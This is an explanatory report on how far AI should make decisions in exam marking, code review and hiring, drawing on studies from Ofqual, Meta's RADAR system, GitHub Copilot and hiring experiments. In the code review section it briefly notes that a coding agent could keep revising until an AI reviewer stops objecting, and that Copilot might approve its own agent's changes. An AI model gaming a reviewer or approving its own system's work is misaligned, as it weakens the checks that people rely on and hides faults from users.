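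### Texas and Massachusetts

Texas introduced machine marking on a large scale in its state school tests in 2024. The state had redesigned the tests to include many more written answers, which would have needed thousands of temporary human scorers. The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that the state's education agency had trained a scoring program on 3,000 human-scored answers. The program scored every written answer first, and people then rescored about a quarter, including those it had scored with low confidence and those it didn't recognise, such as answers with a lot of slang. The agency expected to save more than $15 million.

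Some school leaders had already noticed more zeros on written answers after a limited trial the previous December. The agency attributed the increase to the mix of students, since many who take the tests in December are retaking one they failed. That explanation is reasonable, but a count of zeros can't confirm or refute it. A better check would be to have people score a random sample of the same answers without seeing the program's scores, then publish the results by student group.

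Families or school districts that disputed a score could ask for a person to rescore the answer, and had to pay $50 if the score did not rise. A fee like this deters frivolous requests, but it also makes the number of successful challenges a poor guide to the number of errors.

A clearer failure occurred in Massachusetts, where AI gave the wrong scores to about 1,400 essays in the state's tests, NBC10 Boston reported in 2025. A teacher in Lowell discovered the problem when she read her third-grade pupils' essays over the summer and saw that the scores didn't match the writing. Her school alerted the district, which contacted the state. The testing contractor then rescored the affected essays, and the state corrected the results before making them final.

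The correction worked because the state had sent preliminary scores and essays to the schools, where they were read by someone who knew the pupils. No pupil had to suspect an error or pay to have it investigated. But the error also affected pupils in many other districts, and it was found only because one teacher read essays during her holidays.

### Why England requires a human marker

In England, AI may not be the only marker of a student's work for a regulated qualification. The exams regulator, Ofqual, told exam boards and other awarding organisations this in September 2023 and later set out the full policy (Ofqual, 2024). The rule follows partly from Ofqual's description of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. The EU's AI Act allows AI marking but treats it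 as high-risk.

*Using AI in marking* (Ofqual, January 2026) calls AI "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Its reasons include concerns about accuracy, bias and whether marks can be explained. Explanation matters because students in England can challenge a mark and ask for a review. If nobody can reliably say why the AI gave an answer 11 marks out of 20, it is hard for the student to challenge the mark or for a reviewer to check it.

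Researchers don't fully understand how human examiners reach their judgments either, as Williamson concedes. She also accepts that AI could remove some of the random error in human marking, get results out sooner and cut costs. But an examiner can go back to the mark scheme and defend a mark to a colleague, while a language model's defence may not describe what led to the mark.

Williamson also raises problems that a more accurate system wouldn't solve. Many examiners are practising teachers who use what they learn from marking in the classroom, and schools could lose that expertise. A system trained on this year's marks would keep applying this year's idea of a good answer after teachers had changed their minds. Students might learn to write in whatever style the system rewards. Students who have worked for years towards an exam also expect an expert to read what they wrote. Williamson treats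 this as part of a social contract that AI could break even if its marks were correct.

Better evidence could overcome the objections about accuracy, but the objection about expectations depends on what students and the public will accept. They might come to prefer a machine that marked more consistently, but Ofqual can't infer that from a high QWK.

The rule still allows many uses of AI, and Ofqual considers it promising for training new examiners and checking human marks. An exam board could, for example, have AI mark every script after the examiner and send those with large disagreements to a senior examiner. This would cost more than AI marking alone, but a student would not get a lower mark just because the AI had marked too close to the middle.

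Ofqual updated its AI policy in July 2026 but kept its regulatory approach the same, according to its notice in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. The main change was in emphasis. The 2024 version stressed caution about untested technology, while Ofqual now talks about enabling "safe AI driven innovation and growth" and keeping its rules proportionate. The update covers how awarding organisations may use AI and how students' use of it affects assessment. RM, which is adding AI marking to its exam platform, says in *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* that some countries want to move faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow.

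### Referring the doubtful answers to people

The industry's main argument is that exam boards should compare AI with human marking as it works in practice. The e-Assessment Association, a professional body whose members include technology companies, points out in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* that examiners get tired, disagree and drift from the standard over time. Exam boards already use double marking and statistical checks for this reason. The association wants to add AI to these measures and have people concentrate on the difficult answers.

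The association cites a project in which AI agreed with carefully checked human marks more than 91% of the time, across tens of thousands of answers. The system referred answers to a person when its confidence was low and kept records so that people could examine each decision. Agreement was much higher than the chatbots achieved on psychology assignments. But the association doesn't say how close two marks had to be to count as agreement, or what kinds of questions the students answered. Agreement of 91% would be much more remarkable for long essays than for one-mark factual answers.

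If the 91% applies to all answers before any referral, the AI would disagree with the checked mark on about 9,000 of every 100,000. Referral helps only if the system has low confidence on most of those 9,000. If it refers two thirds of them, the other 3,000 wrong marks go through unchecked.

Whether a system's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy depends on the system. Corsi and colleagues asked the three chatbots how confident they were in each mark and found the answers uninformative. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, however, the trained systems' confidence matched their accuracy well. The association's proposal is therefore more plausible for a system that an exam board has trained and tested on its own questions than for a general chatbot. The board would have to repeat the test for each new subject, and probably for new kinds of question.

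Even a well-tested system can give a wrong mark with high confidence when an answer is unlike any in its training data, or fail because of a technical fault. An exam board should therefore also have examiners mark a random sample of the answers the AI marked with high confidence, without seeing the AI's marks. If 3,000 of those marks were wrong, examiners checking a 5% sample would find about 150 of them. That would be enough to show that there was a problem, and perhaps which questions or students it affected. The other 2,850 or so answers would still have the wrong mark unless the board traced the cause and rescored them, as Massachusetts did.

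## Should an AI code reviewer comment on changes or approve them?

Code review is one of the more promising areas in which to let AI make the decision, and some companies already do. A software team can often undo a bad change for all its users within minutes, whereas an exam board that finds a wrong mark has to trace and rescore every affected script.

### How a change gets into a program

Programmers who share a codebase usually edit a copy and then propose the change, typically in what the code-hosting site GitHub calls a pull request. A pull request shows every added or deleted line, with a description of what the change is for. Automated tests check that the program still behaves as it should, for example that it refuses a wrong password. Other programmers read the change and comment on particular lines, and the author replies or edits the code. Many projects also require at least one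 approval from someone other than the author. Once the change has its approvals and passes the tests, someone merges it into the shared code.

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied code review at Microsoft. Of the 873 programmers who answered their survey, 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But only 14% of the 570 review comments the researchers classified were about defects, and most of those were small logic errors. About twice as many comments suggested improvements, such as making the code easier to read.

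Reviewers also learn from what they read. Sixteen of the 17 people interviewed gave this as a reason for reviewing. One tester discovered a new feature while reviewing it and realised he could use it in his own work. Managers valued review because it meant more than one person understood each part of the program. This learning rarely shows in the comments because it comes from reading the code. If people stop reading changes because an AI approves them, a team can lose this knowledge even if the AI catches every bug.

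### Early trials at Google and Beko

*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's AutoCommenter, an earlier-generation AI reviewer that learned from past human comments to spot departures from Google's coding guidelines. It didn't look for bugs, so the study doesn't count defects found. In July 2023, Google gave the tool to a random half of its developers. Reviews took about as long as before, although developers with the tool wrote code slightly faster. The team later estimated that developers fixed about 40% of the problems it pointed out.

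In early use, only 54% of developers' ratings of the tool's comments were positive. The team stopped the tool from citing 22 guidelines and rewrote many of its explanations, which raised the figure to about 80%. Some of the discarded comments were correct but trivial, such as those pointing out a missing full stop. Developers rated only about one comment in ten, so the share of all comments that were unhelpful could be higher or lower than 20%.

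*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) stud ​ied a GPT-4-based reviewer at Beko, a home appliance maker. Developers had to label what they did with each comment. They marked 73.8% as "resolved" and 21.3% as "won't fix", meaning the comment was wrong or impossible to act on.

The 73.8% probably overstates how many problems developers fixed. It represents about 1,040 comments, but the researchers counted only 157 commits (saved sets of edits) after review comments. One commit can address several comments, but some developers may also have clicked "resolved" just to clear the list. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that closing a comment does not establish that someone fixed the problem.

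The average pull request at Beko took 5 hours and 52 minutes to close before the company adopted the tool and 8 hours and 20 minutes afterwards. Pull requests took longer in two of the three projects and about half as long in the third. The extra time may have gone into fixing real faults or dismissing bad advice, but the study doesn't show which. Human reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, so the AI added to their work instead of replacing it.

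### Faster reviews and more bugs caught

AI reviewers can now search a whole codebase and run programs before commenting. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of their use, analysed 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects. After these newer reviewers arrived, the time to reach a decision fell by 2.5 days per thousand lines of code, from 8.5, in projects that had adopted AI gradually. It fell by 4.5 days, from 10.4, in projects that adopted the newer reviewers rapidly. A third group, which had already relied heavily on older AI reviewers, got no faster. Some of the improvement is probably real, because reviews lasting more than two days also became less common, but time per line can also fall because changes get bigger.

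Zhong and colleagues conclude that review quality did not improve, but they measured warning signs in the review process, not bugs. The warning sign that increased most was the same reviewer covering at least half of an author's changes, which happens automatically when a tool reviews everything.

More worryingly, people added little when an AI reviewed first. The AI typically summarised the change and a person replied with one short comment. In one case the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change.

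The best evidence on bugs comes from a benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). It contains 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that someone later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging. The researchers gave AI reviewers each change without telling them that it contained a bug.

The best system, using Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in one of its top five comments 71.9% of the time. A model from the same company had scored 47.7% five months earlier. Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Adding its comments to the human reviews would therefore have raised the share of bugs caught from 50% to 82.1%.

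That calculation assumes people act on every correct comment. In a controlled study that Yang and colleagues cite, expert developers who received AI reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

The same figures also support letting AI approve changes. If Claude Opus 5 had replaced the human reviewers, it would have missed about a fifth of the bugs they caught but found nearly two thirds of those they missed. However, the 50% figure for human reviewers comes from how the researchers built the benchmark, and human reviewers were better at spotting hard-to-maintain code. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms, so it can't show how often requiring AI approval would hold up a sound change.

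Another result counts against letting AI reviewers approve changes. Their scores fell by up to 25.5% on private code from one large company, partly because more of the bugs were impossible to see without knowing the rest of the project.

### When an AI's approval counts

According to GitHub's earlier documentation, its AI reviewer, Copilot, always left a comment and never an approval, so its reviews could not satisfy a project's approval rule. GitHub changed this in September 2026. Every Copilot review now includes an opinion on whether the change is ready to approve, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). By default this opinion is only advice, but an administrator can allow Copilot to give approvals that count towards the required number.

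GitHub lets administrators choose which files Copilot may approve, and a company can forbid Copilot approvals across all its projects. If anyone edits a change after Copilot has approved it, the approval lapses, as a human reviewer's would.

Organisations can still use the tool only for advice. The UK's Ministry of Justice tells staff in a guide that they don't have to follow all of Copilot's suggestions and that its comments don't replace the existing approval process.

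### How Meta approves changes automatically

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has gone much further with RADAR, a system that has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). Meta built it because its programmers were each making 51% more changes than a year earlier, mostly thanks to AI, and human reviewers were falling behind.

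RADAR first sends some changes straight to human reviewers, including changes to open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law and code that needs additional reviews. For most other changes, a machine-learning model then estimates how likely each one is to cause an incident in the live service, and ranks it against other changes. Finally, a language model reads the code and must place every edit in a safe category, such as deleting unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If it detects a possible bug or security hole, the change goes to a person.

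The usual risk threshold depends on who or what wrote the change:

| Source of the change | Risk score must be among | AI reads each change | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script that people have already approved | No score needed | No | None |
| AI tool with a strong safety record | The safest 50% | Yes | None, but a person can stop the merge during a delay |
| Other approved AI tools | The safest 20% | Yes | None, but a person can stop the merge during a delay |
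| Person | The safest 5% | Yes | After merging, or none if the change passes stricter checks |

Divisions within Meta can set their own thresholds, and one effectively ignores the risk score for AI-written changes. Also, if changes that Meta's main AI coding tool made under a particular set of instructions caused an incident in the past 60 days, new changes made under those instructions need human review.

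Programmers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. Meta doesn't publish the underlying rates. The comparison can't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because RADAR gets the safest changes.

Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes cause 60% of incidents. Each of the other changes is then about 13 times less likely to cause an incident than one of the riskiest, even if all changes get equally good reviews. RADAR mostly handles changes from well inside the safer group, so this selection could explain much of the fiftyfold difference. The rates also cover everything RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 changes that it didn't merge itself.

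Experts at Meta examined every incident that did occur and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This supports RADAR more directly than the rates do, although the experts were judging their own company's system with hindsight.

RADAR evidently saves time, but it's hard to say how much. Adams and colleagues report that it cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a duration can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took over 330% longer. They also report that the median time changes spend in review fell by 35%.

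### Two one-line changes

Suppose a programmer corrects "recieve" to "receive" on a help page. If the AI can only comment, it has nothing useful to add, and the correction waits several hours for a colleague to glance at it. If the team lets the AI approve changes to help pages, the correction can go live in minutes. If the correction introduces a new typo, a reader will probably notice and someone can fix it.

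Suppose the same programmer edits one line of the login code so that users stay logged in for 30 days instead of 30 minutes. She explains in the description that customers were tired of logging in. The change passes the tests, which check only that a login lasts for the configured time. But many of the customers are libraries where strangers share computers, which is why a colleague chose 30 minutes.

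If AI can only comment, it might comment on shared computers, and the programmer would then check. If it doesn't, the colleague who has to approve the change may remember why the limit was so short. But if AI can approve the change, it may do so based on the programmer's description. Yang and colleagues found a similar failure in a real project, where every model endorsed a faulty condition because the author's description and a note in the code both stated what the condition was supposed to do.

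The team can restore the old limit in a minute, but by then a stranger may have read someone's private messages. Reversing a change protects users only from harm that has not yet happened. A simple formula separates the two kinds of harm:

expected harm = *p* × (*h* × *t* + *L*)

Here *p* is the chance that the change is faulty, *h* is the harm per hour that reversing it would stop, *t* is the number of hours before someone reverses it, and *L* is the harm that reversing it cannot undo.

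Suppose both changes have a 1% chance of being faulty. A faulty help page does $1 of harm an hour for 100 hours and no lasting harm, so the expected harm is $1, which is less than the cost of a colleague's time to review it. A faulty login change does $50 of harm an hour for 200 hours, plus $100,000 of lasting harm, so the expected harm is $1,100. If a human reviewer would catch half of such faults, the review is worth $550, well above the cost of an hour of work. Reversing the login change instantly would reduce the expected harm only to $1,000, because nearly all of it is lasting.

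Both changes alter a single line, so a rule that let AI approve all small changes would allow both. A rule based on the type of file works better, especially if it lists what AI may approve instead of what it may not. If someone forgets to list a safe file, a colleague has to spend a minute reviewing it, but forgetting to forbid a dangerous file could let a serious fault through.

### Why code suits machine approval, and where it doesn't

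*The End of Code Review* (2026) makes the boldest case for approval by AI, arguing that AI can now achieve every goal of human review, including spreading knowledge, at lower cost. It also argues that when people must approve AI-written code, their approvals create a bottleneck and give only an appearance of assurance.

AI comments alone may not remove the code review bottleneck. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the number of changes. The most overloaded teams may have been the most eager to use it, which could hide a benefit. But a person still has to read a change after AI comments on it, whereas AI approval can remove that step.

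Code also has advantages that essays and job applications lack. Tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on any reviewer's opinion, and a team can release a change to a few users before everyone gets it. A programmer whose change an AI declines to approve can ask a colleague instead, and has not lost a degree or a job. Meta's system automatically sends the changes it doesn't approve to people. False rejections therefore do little harm, and the team can set a strict standard to reduce false acceptances. A strict standard would be much harder to justify in hiring.

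But tests check only what someone thought to test. If the same AI writes the code and its tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. Users are most at risk from a wrongly approved change, but they never see it and can't object to it. A security hole may go unnoticed for months, so a low reversal rate is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

AI now writes much of the code it reviews. Zhong and colleagues cite a figure of 75% for new code at Google, and GitHub (2026) has extended Copilot's reviews to changes written by Copilot's own coding agent. Similar systems may share blind spots, and a coding agent can keep revising until the reviewer stops objecting, just as an author can with an AI judge of papers. When a project requires approvals, GitHub doesn't let the person who asked Copilot to write a change supply one. Copilot shouldn't be able to approve its own agent's work either, but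 the announcement of its new approval powers doesn't rule that out.

Yang and colleagues conclude that AI can work without human review only on narrow changes with minor consequences, and that an accountable person should decide on the rest. That seems right for now, but given the jump from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months, teams should probably check often, on their own code, which changes AI can handle alone.

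Even if AI gets better at finding bugs, programmers who stop reviewing changes may still lose knowledge of the code. *The End of Code Review* is right that AI can explain a change to anyone who asks, but a programmer who never reads the login code may not know there is anything to ask about. Adams and colleagues think this loss is acceptable at Meta so far, because RADAR's changes are unlike those that people usually review, but they warn that this could change as RADAR takes on more. A team that lets AI approve routine changes could still have its programmers take turns reading some of them after merging, when doing so wouldn't delay anyone.

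## What happens when AI coaches job applicants, and when it screens them?

When an AI rejects a job applicant, the applicant usually can't ask a colleague to take another look, as a programmer can. Applicants also compete for a limited number of jobs, so advice that helps one of them get a job may keep another from getting it. And if every applicant gets the same help, employers may find it harder to tell them apart.

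### Fewer mistakes and more hires

The largest experiment on coaching applicants took place in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, studied 480,948 people signing up to find freelance work on an online labour market. Each had to write a profile, which served as a CV. For a random half, a writing tool underlined mistakes and awkward phrases and suggested corrections, which applicants could accept or ignore, but it did not write the profile for them.

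About 195,000 people wrote a profile and got the platform's approval. Within a month, 3.3% of those with the tool had found work on the platform, compared with 3.1% of those without it. That is an 8% increase (plausible range 3% to 13%), or about one extra person hired for every 400 who had the tool. Both groups sent the same number of applications and asked for the same pay, so the difference probably came from how employers reacted to the profiles. The tool improved spelling only among the weaker half of spellers.

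Van Inwegen and colleagues consider two reasons why employers might prefer a well-written CV. Clear writing may make it easier to see what the applicant can do, or employers may treat good writing as a sign of ability. If the second reason is right, the tool lets weaker applicants imitate stronger ones, and employers should be disappointed once the work is done. Employers' private ratings after each job showed no such disappointment, averaging 8.84 out of 10 for workers who had the tool and 8.835 for those who didn't.

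These ratings are weaker evidence than they look. Only about 7% of the people who found work after using the tool would not have found it otherwise. If employers had rated those people one point lower than everyone else, the group's average would have fallen by about 0.07 points, which is within the margin of error. The researchers calculate that they would probably have detected an even smaller shortfall, but that seems optimistic. The experiment also can't show whether the extra hires took jobs from other applicants, or what would happen if everyone had the tool.

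### When anyone can send a tailored letter

The main objection to coaching comes from the economics of signalling. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can reveal ability if it costs able people less than others. Suppose a tailored letter raises a freelancer's chance of winning a $200 job by five percentage points, which makes the letter worth $10. An expert who already sees how to do the job can write it in 15 minutes, and her time is worth $20 an hour, so it costs her $5. Someone who has to research the problem first needs an hour, which costs $20. Only the expert will write the letter, so the employer can infer that an applicant who sends one understands the job. If an AI writes such letters instantly and for free, both applicants will send one, and the employer can't use the letters to tell who understands the job.

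In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect among applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a large marketplace for short projects. They used a language model to measure how closely each application fitted the job post. Before language models became popular, a clearly more tailored application (by one standard deviation) improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, on a platform where most bids were between $30 and $250. Workers who tailored their applications had also spent more time on them and were more likely to complete the job. After language models became popular, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had generally taken less effort.

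Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without written applications, so that employers could judge only by price and by facts such as a worker's record. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to charge more, and without a written application they had no good way to show they were worth it.

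The simulation removes all the information in written applications, which is more than AI has done so far. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the same platform's introduction of an AI letter-writing tool in April 2023, using data on 5.8 million applications over eight months. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it.

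The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by about 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell them apart from the others, so workers who still wrote their own letters benefited less from tailoring them. Employers with recent hiring experience reacted more strongly, perhaps because they knew what applications used to look like.

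Employers turned instead to workers' reputation scores, which summarise past jobs on the platform. The correlation between these scores and replies rose by 22%. The scores are harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers don't have them. They may also be a poor substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible facts about workers explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

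Cui and colleagues found no change in wages, jobs filled or jobs completed. This suggests that the market worked better than the simulation implies, at least over the first few months. But the same number of jobs could have gone to different people, so the result doesn't rule out a loss for the most able workers.

Most workers sent the AI's letter with little or no editing. The same worker was more likely to get an offer when she spent longer editing. A one-standard-deviation increase in editing time was associated with a rise in the offer rate equal to about two thirds of the average rate. Workers may edit more when a job suits them, so editing may not fully explain the higher offer rate.

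The spelling experiment and the letter studies disagree less than they seem to, because the spelling tool corrected what applicants had to say about themselves, while the letter tool supplied the understanding of the job that employers had been looking for. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) found both effects in experiments where some people had access to ChatGPT when applying for jobs or pitching to investors. Access made employers' and investors' judgments 4–9% less accurate overall, but more accurate when applicants came from non-English-speaking countries, presumably because poor English had been hiding their ability. More than 80% of the jobseekers in the spelling experiment lived in such countries, which may partly explain why employers had no complaints.

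### Why a person may never see a low-ranked application

If written applications are less informative and take almost no effort to send, employers have less reason to read the larger number they receive. Many now use software to make the first selection. It typically extracts each applicant's education and experience from the CV, removes anyone who lacks a stated requirement, and scores the rest against the job description. A recruiter then opens the highest-scoring applications and chooses whom to interview.

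Suppose 500 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and the recruiter has time to read only the top 25 applications. A person chooses among those 25, but the software's ranking rules out the other 475, even if it never labels anyone as rejected. The employer may still say that a person makes every hiring decision.

It is also hard to discover that the software has ranked a good applicant too low. A recruiter can spot an unsuitable applicant ranked 10th by reading the CV or holding an interview, but no later stage corrects the error if the software ranks an excellent applicant 200th. The employer eventually learns how well its hires perform, but not how well the people it turned away would have done.

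### Names, wording and position in the pile

Researchers usually test a model for discrimination by giving it equivalent CVs with names that suggest different groups. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models released over three years this way, with about 24,000 paired tests per model for race and 48,000 for gender. Only one model favoured names associated with white applicants, and it also favoured men's names. Models that favoured names associated with Black applicants tended to favour women's names as well.

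Other tests have found bias in different directions. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites earlier audits that found racial and gender gaps in rankings by GPT models, and a large experiment in which several models gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that a preference for women seems to be common in current models, but it also describes a study in which ChatGPT's assessments of candidates reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements in male-dominated fields.

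An employer therefore can't rely on someone else's audit to establish that a model is fair or whom it will disadvantage. It has to test the system with its own job descriptions and instructions, and it should compare more than overall averages. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a partly automated public employment service, in which equal overall results hid gaps by age, salary and combinations of characteristics.

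AI screening can be unfair for reasons unrelated to who the applicant is. *Can AI Judge You?* cites an audit in which candidate order and the model's handling of ties mattered about as much as the demographic differences the audit was meant to measure. An applicant could lose an interview because the software read her CV second. Employers can reduce this problem by running each comparison in both orders.

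### Models that prefer their own writing

Language models also tend to favour CVs they wrote themselves. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs written by people before generative AI was widespread and had several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, write their own versions. They then asked the models to choose between versions of the same CV. After adjusting for quality, they found that major commercial and open models had a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own version over the human one, on a scale where zero means no preference.

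Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. For example, if an applicant with a human-written CV had a 10% chance, an equally qualified applicant who used the employer's model would have a chance of about 12% to 16%. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smaller in agriculture and the arts.

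The researchers tested two remedies. One was an instruction to ignore where a CV came from and judge only its content. The other was a majority vote between the main model and smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. The remedies reduced the preference for AI-written CVs by 17% to 63%, depending on the model. Even a 63% reduction would leave a bias of 80% at about 30%.

Some of the preference may be reasonable, because adjusting fully for quality is difficult and a rewritten CV may be easier to follow. The spelling experiment suggests that human employers like clearer CVs too. The shortlists were also simulated, and newer models may behave differently. But even if the effect is only half as large in practice, it would pressure applicants to let an AI rewrite their CVs whether or not they need help, and an audit that checked only for race and gender bias would miss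 it.

Using one model for coaching and another for screening would have limited benefit here. DeepSeek-V3 showed a strong bias toward its own CVs over those of a rival model, but GPT-4o showed no consistent bias toward its own over other models'. Applicants who use no AI are the most clearly disadvantaged.

### An AI interviewer and a human decision

The best evidence in favour of AI in hiring comes from a system that interviews applicants but does not rank or reject them. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company hiring customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice AI, or a choice between the two.

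The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and asked its own follow-up questions. At the start of the call, it told applicants that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Applicants then took a standard test of English and reasoning. A human recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test scores, and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants who | AI interviewer | Human interviewer | Relative increase |
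|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% | 12% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% | 18% |
| Were still in the job after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% | 17% |

PSG's recruiters had not expected this. In Jabarian and Henkel's survey, 61% predicted the AI's interviews would be worse, and only 15% predicted a higher offer rate.

The AI interviews led to more people starting work, but those people were no more likely to stay. In both groups, 82% of the people who started the job were still there a month later. That is still a good result, since hiring more people could easily have meant hiring worse ones. In a newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report that the hired workers' productivity did not decline.

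Jabarian and Henkel think the AI did better because it collected more useful information. Half of its interviews covered at least 10 of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Recruiters scored the AI's interviews higher than their own.

Two other differences may have contributed. The AI could call at any time, so its interviews took place much sooner, in a market where applicants often apply to several recruiters at once and take the first good offer. Human interviewers also ended more interviews early, for example because the applicant lived too far away. In doing so they made the decision themselves, whereas the AI usually continued the interview and left the decision to the review. Some of the AI's advantage may therefore come from its smaller role in rejecting applicants.

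The AI interviewer is hard to place on the authority ladder. It gave the recruiters no score or recommendation to follow, but it chose the follow-up questions, and a recruiter can't give an applicant credit for experience that the interviewer never asked about. The recruiters seem to have been somewhat wary of this. When the AI had conducted the interview, they gave less weight to their interview score and more to the language test. They could also check the impression the transcript gave against the recording and an independent test.

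eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI interview as one of their own. Presumably this was because they had not been on the call. An employer could try to save this time by having the AI summarise and score its interviews, but that would be a different system, and the trial would not be good evidence for it.

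The trial also covered only one recruitment company and one kind of entry-level job. The company had no say in the analysis, but Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

### Do applicants mind?

When applicants in the trial could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI. Being able to have the interview immediately was probably a major reason. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally overall, though they found the AI less natural. About 3% of those who spoke to the AI reported feeling discriminated against because of their gender, compared with about 6% of those who spoke to a person. Only 14% of the people invited to the survey completed it, so these percentages are less reliable than the hiring results. The AI had technical problems in 7% of interviews, and 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI.

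Surveys elsewhere suggest much more resistance. In a 2023 Pew survey cited in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), about two thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. The recruitment software company Greenhouse surveyed 2,950 job seekers in five countries, and 38% said they had withdrawn from a hiring process because it included an AI interview (HR Reporter, *Job interview bots?*). In the same survey, 70% said nobody had clearly told them about the AI beforehand. Applicants in the Philippines knew that they were talking to an AI and that a person would decide, which may explain some of the difference. They were also generally optimistic about AI.

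Letting applicants choose their interviewer can hurt some of them. Those who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores on average, so an employer could treat the choice as a sign of weakness. Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi modelled this using data from the trial, as described in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*. In the model, applicants benefited from having the choice if employers ignored it, but weaker applicants did worse than under random assignment if employers used it as information. An employer that offers the choice for applicants' convenience should therefore hide it from the people who make the hiring decision.

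### Giving unfamiliar applicants a chance

An AI that ranks applicants can also be designed to correct a common fault in hiring software. Most hiring software learns from past hires, so it favours people who resemble them. If a company has rarely interviewed philosophy graduates, the software has little evidence about them and will tend to reject them, so the company will collect little more.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a screening algorithm that deliberately takes some chances on unfamiliar applicants. It adds a bonus to an applicant's score when there is little evidence about people like them:

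score = estimated chance of being hired + bonus for uncertainty

An unusual degree subject, home region or work history can earn the bonus, HR Dive reports.

Suppose a company has interviewed 400 economics graduates and hired 60 (15%), but has interviewed only ten philosophy graduates and hired one (10%). Ordinary software would favour the next economist. An algorithm that adds a bonus of one standard error (a usual measure of how uncertain an estimate is) gives the economist a score of about 17% and the philosopher about 19%, so the philosopher gets the interview. If the company interviews ten more philosophers and hires none, their score falls to about 10% and the algorithm favours economists again. If it hires three of the ten, philosophers have the better record, and the company has found good applicants it would otherwise have missed.

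Li and colleagues tested the approach on recruitment records from a Fortune 500 company hiring for professional jobs. An automated screen there rejects most applicants, and only about 10% of those interviewed receive an offer, according to MIT Sloan. The team compared the exploring algorithm with a conventional one trained once on past data and another that kept updating its data. They found that the exploring algorithm selected interviewees the company was more likely to hire, and that the group was also more diverse.

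The researchers had to estimate how applicants the company never interviewed would have done, because the records don't include those outcomes. They also measured quality by the company's own hiring decisions, so if its interviewers reject good people for bad reasons, the algorithm will learn to predict those rejections. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that automated screening must repeat past hiring patterns. A human recruiter with 25 interview slots may be reluctant to give one to an applicant who will probably fail, even if the company would learn something from the interview.

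### What rejected applicants can learn

A rejected applicant often wants to know what to change before applying elsewhere. The employer is best placed to explain, but may not answer. The law firm Kelley Drye describes one case in *The Algorithm Ate My Residency and Other Stories for Employers*. A man applying for hospital training posts kept getting rejections while similar applicants got interviews. He had described time off for a life-threatening illness as leave for "personal reasons", and suspected that AI software had marked him down for it. He asked what had happened and got no answers.

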